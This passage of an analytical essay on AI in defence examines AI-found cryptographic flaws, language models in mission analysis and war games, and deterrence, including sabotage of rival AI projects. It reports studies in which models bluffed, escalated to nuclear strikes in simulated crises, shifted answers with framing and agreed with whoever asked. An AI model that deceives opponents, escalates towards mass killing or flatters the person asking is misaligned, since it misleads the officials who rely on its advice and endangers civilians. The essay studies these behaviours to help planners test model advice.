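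The case for reporting a flaw is now much stronger when it is in software that a country's own hospitals, banks and armed forces use. Keeping a flaw makes more sense if it exists only in equipment that the adversary uses, such as a military radio built for its army. In either case, the agency should review the decision every few months instead of once, because the chance that someone else has found the flaw keeps growing. When it reports a flaw, it should include a tested fix if it can, so that the report doesn't join the thousands already waiting.

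### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, raises a harder version of the same choice. A programmer can usually fix a mistake in one program without changing any others, but a flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme weakens every program that uses it, and all of them have to switch to a different scheme.

In July 2026, Mythos Preview and one researcher found such a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and that the attack effectively halves the strength of the key. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so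 a scheme that falls from 128 bits to 64 becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result. Because HAWK was not yet in use, the discovery did no damage and may have prevented a good deal.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, did not announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said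 they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The reported request for a pause would serve both the NSA's defensive work and its eavesdropping. A pause would keep dangerous knowledge from adversaries until people had replaced the weak schemes. It would also give the NSA more time to read messages that those schemes protect. Outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more to the agency, and both may have mattered.

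The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The HAWK result supports this, since any government with a comparable model could afford $100,000. A short delay in publishing the details of an attack is easier to defend than slowing the research because it gives users time to change schemes, though it protects them only if someone tells them to change.

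Allied governments depend on many of the same schemes, and while the findings stay restricted they may not know whether their own systems are affected. They can still prepare by listing which scheme each important system uses and practising a replacement on one system. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody was using it, but a government will probably need years to replace a scheme in its radios, satellites and identity cards.

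## Using AI in defence planning and war games

Intelligence has little effect until a planning staff uses it to decide where forces should go and what they should do there. The staff estimates what the adversary might do, drafts several plans (called courses of action), tests them in a war game and schedules supplies. Similar analysis helps a ministry choose which forces to buy. Language models already do part of this work, but their use for the tasks that need the most judgement is mostly still being tested.

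### From the adversary's options to the forces to buy

Suppose an ally fears that a neighbour will try to take one of its islands. Its planners first list what the neighbour could do, such as landing troops, blockading the island or mining its harbour. In American doctrine this is part of mission analysis, in which the staff sets out its tasks, limits, facts and assumptions before anyone proposes a plan. People already ask language models to do mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements from planning experts.

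The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of models met 58 percent of requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the model had to infer it. The models were weakest at identifying what the commander still needed to find out and which decisions the crisis would force later. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, which are easy to miss in a well-written brief. One brief listed a hostile regime's weaknesses and elsewhere called for publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

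A human planning team takes a week or more to write such a brief, so a quick and incomplete draft could still save time. The 62 percent score is hard to judge because the planners who helped with the study graded briefs but wrote none of their own. In the test, a content filter also cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in every brief on one crisis and in four out of five on another. A planning staff should check whether its version does this before it needs a plan.

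The next task is to draft courses of action. For the island, these might include stationing troops there now, keeping warships nearby, or stockpiling enough supplies for the garrison to hold out. Tools for this are mostly experimental. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes one called COA-GPT, which drafts options within seconds. *IFPV* (2026) presents another that also tests its plans in a simulation. Speed is of little use if the earlier mission analysis was wrong. If it missed the mines, for example, every option could send ships into them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) warns that poor mission analysis makes flawed courses of action much more likely.

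In a war game, players take the two sides and a control team adjudicates, deciding what happens after each move. AI is already common in the supporting work. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a war-gaming practitioner, reports that models can draft scenarios, play a decent enemy, help with adjudication and write the first draft of the report. A game with human players usually runs once or twice, while software can repeat a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions. AI opponents for serving personnel are at an earlier stage. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that Marines and others would soon play against an AI opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

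Supply scheduling is the oldest of these uses. The American military had a program called DART for planning transport as early as the 1991 Gulf War, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) lists logistics among the tasks for which armed forces already use AI. Supply schedules are also the easiest results to check. If an island's port can unload 400 containers a day and its garrison needs 6,000, delivery will take at least 15 days, so any shorter schedule is wrong. No similar calculation can check a prediction that a neighbouring state will back down. Ordinary optimisation software already handles limits like the port's capacity well, so a language model may be most useful for turning written orders into limits the software can use.

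To choose forces, a ministry could run the island game with more missiles, then with more transport ships, and compare the results. There is little public evidence that any ministry relies on language models for this, and ministries should be slow to start, because a warship may serve for 30 years and a thousand simulated games that share one wrong assumption about the enemy may all favour the wrong ship.

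### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as strategists in simulated crises. In each game, two players led opposing fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

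Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to strategic nuclear war, meaning strikes on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

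Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
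| Games won against rivals | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Signalled possible nuclear use | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides also took the milder step of signalling possible nuclear use in 95 percent of games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing.

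The models played very differently. At low levels of conflict Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four against rivals, but it won six of eight against them when there was a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, it held back for most of 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. In another game Gemini threatened the enemy's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

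### Whether the results apply to real advice

The rules account for some of this aggression. Forceful actions gained territory, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until somebody had used a tactical weapon, so the players had a reason to use one. The prompts also encouraged aggression. In one scenario the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered".

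*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only escalate a crisis and caused two of the three strategic wars. It adds that no model chose a tactical strike or worse in more than 11 percent of its actions. This is compatible with the 95 percent figure because an average game lasted about 16 turns, giving the two players about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 percent of games would include at least one.

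A real leader also has advisers who can object, allies to consult and a country to lose, while Payne's models decided alone and had nothing at stake. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because the strategic texts they learn from are mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept defeat. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model would capture how strange people are, even if it could mirror their decisions.

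Payne accepts that nobody is about to give a chatbot control of missiles. But Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him saying that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". The rules also can't explain why the models behaved so differently. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against major cities.

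The escalation rates are therefore little guide to the advice a real minister would get from a model. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is more useful to planners, because it suggests that a model that was cautious in testing may not stay cautious when time is short. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change.

### Later experiments and the comparison with people

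*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by asking for single decisions, with no territory to win. It gave eight models 151 scenarios with real countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

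The answers were unstable. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

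Framing can have a larger effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a dispute over Greenland, a prompt that emphasised coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 percent. A prompt about fundamental rules of international law brought it back to 10.9 percent. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, advising a country that was already winning and faced no possible retaliation, launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, though launching guaranteed victory in the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between AI players and say that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

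Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether models are more aggressive than officers or diplomats would be. Studies from 2024 found that older models escalated in simulated conflicts. One of them, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the models tested in these studies are now long out of date.

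### How bad plans show, and how to check them

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game that uses language models should inform planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit. That standard is sensible when models play both sides and adjudicate, because their assumptions then determine what each side tries and whether it works. It seems excessive for a model that suggests enemy moves for officers to criticise. Panda and Reddie favour using models for this kind of support, for writing scenarios and for analysing notes after the game. Staff still need to test what the model produces in these roles.

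Models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks why an ally should station troops on an island will get a persuasive case for it, which the commander may mistake for independent advice. The staff can test for this by submitting the same request twice, once noting that the commander prefers troops and once noting that the commander prefers warships. If the recommendation changes to match the note, it only reflects the commander's stated preference and doesn't help the commander decide.

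A model may also offer several options that all depend on the same thing. To check for this, the staff can write down the easiest way for the neighbour to defeat each option. If mining the harbour would defeat all three plans for the island, the staff needs a plan that doesn't depend on the harbour. At least one officer should draft an option before seeing the model's, since people find it hard to think of alternatives once they have read a good list.

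Unstated assumptions are harder to spot, because every sentence in the plan may be correct. For example, a plan may work only if a neutral country opens its airspace, which nobody has asked it to do. The staff should list what any sound plan must settle before they read the model's plan, then mark what is missing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded their briefs in roughly this way. For *WARBENCH* (2026), three military-law experts similarly turned legal principles into checklists for machine-made plans. The staff should also trace each stated fact to a document and note whether anyone has confirmed it. In the known-facts section of the *MA-Bench* briefs, models made 44 percent of the mistakes that experts had anticipated.

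A staff that asks an AI model a question only once can't tell whether the advice depends on the wording. It should ask at least five times with the options in a different order, then reword the question, add or remove a deadline, and change the names of the countries. An alliance that works in several languages should ask in each of them. When the answers differ, the officers should look for what the choice depends on instead of taking the most common answer. Consistent advice can still be bad. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

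In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) supports wider military use of AI but wants the Pentagon to measure the quality of decisions. A staff could start in its own exercises by having a model predict each move of the human opponents and counting how often its predictions are right. Some of these exercises should have a deadline, since Payne's models predicted their opponents fairly well in open-ended games but sometimes missed a sudden nuclear attack when time was running out.

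## Using AI to deter an adversary

To deter an attack, a state needs a way to defeat or punish it, the will to do so, and an adversary who believes it has both. AI can add a good deal to the state's capability, but it often makes the adversary harder to convince. It can replace the will to act only if the government lets a machine carry out the threat.

### Showing a capability without losing it

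An ally whose planners fear that a neighbour will seize an island can use AI for deterrence by denial in fairly ordinary ways. Software that compares satellite images might spot gathering landing craft a week early, in time to send troops. Drones that find ships on their own would increase the neighbour's losses in a landing, and repairing flaws in the electricity grid would keep the island's radar running. The neighbour can learn about most of these measures without becoming much better at defeating them. For example, it can't exploit a flaw in the grid that engineers have already repaired, even if it knows about the repair.

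Deterrence by punishment is harder. Suppose the ally has used a model to find a way into the neighbour's railway signals, and threatens to stop the trains if troops land. If the ally keeps the flaw secret, the neighbour has little reason to believe the threat. If it stops one train to prove it can, the neighbour's engineers will look for the flaw and may repair it within days. A vague warning wouldn't help much either, since an ally that had found nothing could issue the same one.

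A government that parades 200 tanks has a milder version of this problem. Rivals may respond by buying anti-tank missiles, but that takes years, and the tanks remain dangerous in the meantime. Software, unlike tanks, also can't be counted in satellite photographs. One model can run as a single copy or as ten thousand, on computers that were used for office work the day before, and a better version may replace it within a month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore both expect to win a war. One of them may also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks.

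An expert can't examine an AI model's parameters and prove to a sceptical rival what the model will or won't do. Arms-control inspectors once had a similar problem with missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

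One partial solution is to demonstrate a capability without revealing how it works. The ally could invite the neighbour's military attaché to watch its defences shoot down a swarm of drones, without showing him the software. He might suspect that the ally had staged the exercise, so the ally should repeat it in bad weather and let him choose the direction of attack. The ally could also run the island's grid by hand for two days to show that sabotage would achieve little, which would reveal almost nothing secret.

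Companies sometimes do this signalling unintentionally. When Anthropic published what Mythos could do, foreign ministries could learn roughly what kind of tool American agencies might have, but not whether those agencies had fielded it. AI seems more useful for deterrence by denial than by punishment, mainly because a good defence keeps more of its value after the adversary learns about it.

### Finding every launcher

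Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. These forces limit what even a much richer state can demand. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview, points out that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but can't simply impose its wishes, because Russia could retaliate. If AI let one side destroy all of the other's weapons at once, that limit on its demands would disappear.

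States protect many of their nuclear weapons by hiding them. Russia, China and North Korea move missiles around on large lorries, and several states keep others on submarines. AI could help an attacker find them by comparing thousands of satellite images, learning which support vehicles usually travel with a launcher, and combining faint signals from many sensors. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today because the attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy silos before the defender can fire from them.

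A state that hides its launchers has an advantage, because finding all of them is harder than finding any one. Suppose it has 20 mobile launchers and its adversary finds each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.99, the chance of finding all 20 is about 82 percent.

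*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adapts a formula from older work on nuclear crises to calculate how much an attacker would need to gain to justify a first strike. In the formula, p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy completely, V is the value of doing so, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the attack itself. Attacking is worthwhile only if pV is greater than (1 − p)D + I. The table leaves out I and assumes that the attacker destroys every launcher it finds.

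| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 20 | Average number missed | Gain needed, as a multiple of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Even the odds in the third row should deter most governments. If one surviving launcher could destroy five cities, the attacker would have to value victory more than one of its own cities and accept a nearly one-in-five chance of losing all five. In October 1962, American generals told President Kennedy that at best they could destroy 90 percent of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade instead of attacking them.

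Real errors are correlated, and this matters more than the exact percentages. Suppose the software finds 99 percent of launchers nine times out of ten, but only 59 percent the other time, when the defender uses a new kind of camouflage net. The average is still 95 percent. The chance of finding all 20 rises from 36 to about 74 percent, but if the nets make the strike fail, about eight launchers survive instead of one or two. The attacker can't tell beforehand whether the nets are in use, and tests on older images would not reveal the problem.

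The attacker must also destroy each launcher after finding it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then a lorry averaging 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found. If the attacker finds each launcher with a probability of 0.99 and then destroys it with a probability of 0.97, the chance of eliminating all 20 falls from 82 to 44 percent. The defender can also draw warheads away with plywood decoys, hide launchers in tunnels, move them at night or attack the satellites. Better software may overcome some of these measures, but the defender can use AI too, for instance to test which decoys fool a detector.

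The simplest countermeasure is to build more launchers. If a state has 200, an adversary with a 99 percent chance of finding each one has only a 13 percent chance of finding them all. AI may therefore weaken a small nuclear state's deterrent long before it threatens a large state's. A government that fears this has a reason to expand its arsenal even if no rival can yet find its launchers.

In an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superhuman AI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall and colleagues, he expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to end it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a large technological lead might make a first strike feasible,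 but not certain enough to justify the risk. Both arguments address whether an attacker would choose to strike. They are less reassuring about the defender, who has to decide in a crisis whether its launchers are still safe and may fire early if it thinks they are not.

### Submarines and faster science

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because the ocean is vast and noisy. An attacker would have to locate all of them at once. If the state with 20 launchers also had two submarines at sea, and its adversary had an even chance of finding each, the adversary's chance of finding every launcher and submarine would drop from 82 to 20 percent.

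Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress, reaching the level otherwise expected around 2130. The United States is replacing its missile submarines with twelve of the new Columbia class. In this scenario, before the last of the twelve first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected the submarines to face at the end of their lives.

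The scenario is an illustration, but Pruet and colleagues explain how it could work. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but existing ones need intense cooling. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make it more practical to spread detectors across the sea. When the OpenAI paper appeared in February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

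Even with a century of new science, a navy would still have to manufacture the sensors, place them across whole oceans, power them and stop the other navy from destroying them. The same science might also make submarines harder to detect. However, a navy can replace a sensor within a few years but has to keep using a submarine hull for decades. To check whether its submarines are becoming easier to find, it could have its best hunters search for them every year with the newest AI and record how long each stays hidden.

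### Warning time and human control

A state that fears losing its weapons on the ground may plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack, which would leave its leader only minutes to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that AI can process radar and satellite data far faster than people can, and might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A reliable assessment that arrives sooner would give the leader more time to think.

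The main technical difficulty is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train such a system on, so engineers must use simulations, which contain assumptions about the enemy. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

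In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it on. A modern system might make fewer such mistakes, but an officer who had seen it work perfectly for ten years would be less likely to doubt it when it failed.

An adversary might also break into the command system. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command network. Many used it, and in one scenario 11 to 21 percent of the groups that could exploit the flaw launched a nuclear attack. Connections between nuclear and conventional networks could increase this risk. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon plans to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to sort the information, and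 the plan also covers nuclear command and communications.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, because a weaker state that was losing ground might see automation as its best protection. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it unlikely that any government would delegate the decision to AI. Its greater concern is that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines will make people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves.

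That worry shows the limits of the pledges, which cover the order to launch but not the information behind it. A president with six minutes to respond to a screen reporting 40 incoming missiles is formally in control but may have no practical way to disagree. The reviewers who approved the Minab school as a target had a similar problem, even though they had far more time. To judge a pledge, an official could ask what the leader would see if the AI were switched off, and whether a second warning system with different sensors and software would have to confirm the warning before anyone woke the president.

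### Whether automated threats are more believable

Carrying out a nuclear threat is often irrational, because the other side would retaliate. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will win if the other driver wants to live. A machine that launches nuclear weapons automatically might serve the same purpose, since it would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences.

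The Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, and the system was meant for retaliation.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would also help an aggressor. They asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone first read a vague warning. Half then read an explicit nuclear threat that Putin would decide whether to carry out, and the other half read one that a computer would carry out automatically.

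After the vague warning, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing it anyway fell from 54 to 45 percent. When the threat was automated, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher than when the threat was Putin's own, and 20 percent strongly opposed defying it, rather than 10.9 percent.

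The researchers then ran two harder tests, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of Parliament. They removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. They describe the evidence for an advantage from automation as "somewhat inconsistent" across all three studies, so the 12-point gain is probably near the upper end of what such a threat could achieve.

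The experiment also left out the signalling problem by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A real adversary would have to work this out from outside, and would suspect that Putin had kept a way to turn it off. Putin could try to prove that he had not, but this is very difficult to do with software.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the side that made them, because they increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament. Members of the public, though not the MPs, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. That fear may help a blackmailer in the short run, but he would face the same risk of an accident as his victims. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that other states may be tempted by automation, but do not recommend it.

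### Claims of decisive advantage

Some people expect AI to end this balance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that.

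*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces an argument through several writers in which AI first takes over AI research, so a small lead grows quickly. The leader's AI then designs new weapons and runs the factories that make them, and finally the leader disarms everyone else with little loss to itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, in Lawfare's summary, that superintelligent AI would locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

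The first step is the most plausible. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. The last step is the least plausible. It requires finding every launcher and submarine, which is hard for the reasons given above, and building billions of drones without provoking an attack in the meantime. Sceptics such as Fearon add that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement, production and training.

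A false belief in decisive advantage could still cause a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments may fear for their countries' survival if the United States gets powerful AI first, and may start a preventive conflict to stop it. According to Pruet and colleagues, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits grow gradually, but attacking early may look like the smaller loss if a sudden jump would leave it defenceless. Its leaders would have to guess which of these to expect.

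### Deterring a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose to turn this danger into a form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner sole control of superintelligence. If every state expects this, none should try to gain such control.

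The threat of sabotage is fairly credible in terms of capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to, at worst, missile strikes. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals verify what happens inside. The clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

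MAIM relies on a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the saboteur therefore doesn't need a second-strike force, and that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Critics doubt that states could observe a rival's AI progress well enough to know when to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A state might also mistake a large purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service as a threat, and its sabotage would provoke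 a needless crisis. If it missed a real breakthrough, it would be left defenceless. Arnold adds that spying could help a state steal the technology it was meant to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that verification would reduce them. They are right that poor information is dangerous with or without MAIM, but a policy of sabotage makes each false alarm more harmful, so the policy has to be judged partly by how good the available information is. The red line has also become harder to see, because AI already does much of the work at the leading laboratories and an outsider would struggle to tell when human researchers were no longer needed.

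Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from the RAND analyst Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, that a state that stops its own project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. Suppose a government expects sabotage to succeed 70 percent of the time. Continuing gives it a 30 percent chance of superintelligence, while stopping gives it none. A government that wants superintelligence badly enough will continue, unless it fears that the sabotage will lead to something worse.

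Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even then, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This argument supports using MAIM to delay a project more than to deter one. The threat deters a determined government mainly by raising the prospect of war between nuclear powers, and that prospect is also the strongest reason not to rely on the threat.

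Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two countries are probably only months apart, according to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary of Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an unbridgeable gap. David Abecassis, another critic, accepts that this might happen but thinks it could take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Nobody has observed the process, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

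Other proposals aim to remove the reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI infrastructure resilient enough that attacking it would be pointless, much as a surprise nuclear attack was against a state with second-strike forces. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Building resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, under which states should not harden their projects too much, because a rival might see a fortified data centre as a bid for dominance.

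The choice depends largely on whether the first state to build superintelligence would win outright. If it would, resilience protects only the leader, and the loser still has a reason to attack. If it would not, bombing a data centre risks nuclear war to prevent something a state could survive. For now, the evidence on hidden launchers and slow production suggests that it would not, which favours the less aggressive policy. The answer also matters to allies, because a government that agrees to host a large data centre for an American laboratory may be making its own territory a target. The government should ask before construction starts who would defend it.

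## Whether civilian AI counts as strategic strength

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government might sabotage a foreign data centre that has never done military work because it fears what the owner could do with it later. Yet some people argue that civilian AI, meaning AI that no armed force or intelligence agency uses, gives a state no strategic strength. If they are right, an ally with excellent AI companies but no military AI is as weak as one with neither, and should spend first on fielding military AI.

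### The sceptical argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Strategic strength is the power to deter or compel other states.
2. A civilian model does neither by itself.
3. Converting it into something that does requires data, organisation and legal authority, which take years to build.
4. In a crisis, only what a state has already fielded counts.

If all four are true, civilian AI gives a state nothing when it most needs strength. Few people defend the whole argument, though many hold parts of it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, is the best-known person who comes close. In April 2026 his company published *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of a book he wrote with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. In the summary, Palantir wrote that "hard power in this century will be built on software" and complained that "free email is not enough". *America’s Discontent with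 Democracy* (Review of Democracy, 2025) summarises the book's complaint that the best engineers make apps for sharing photos and delivering food, which do little for national security. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Karp and Zamiska also expect AI to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, and want American companies to build AI weapons.

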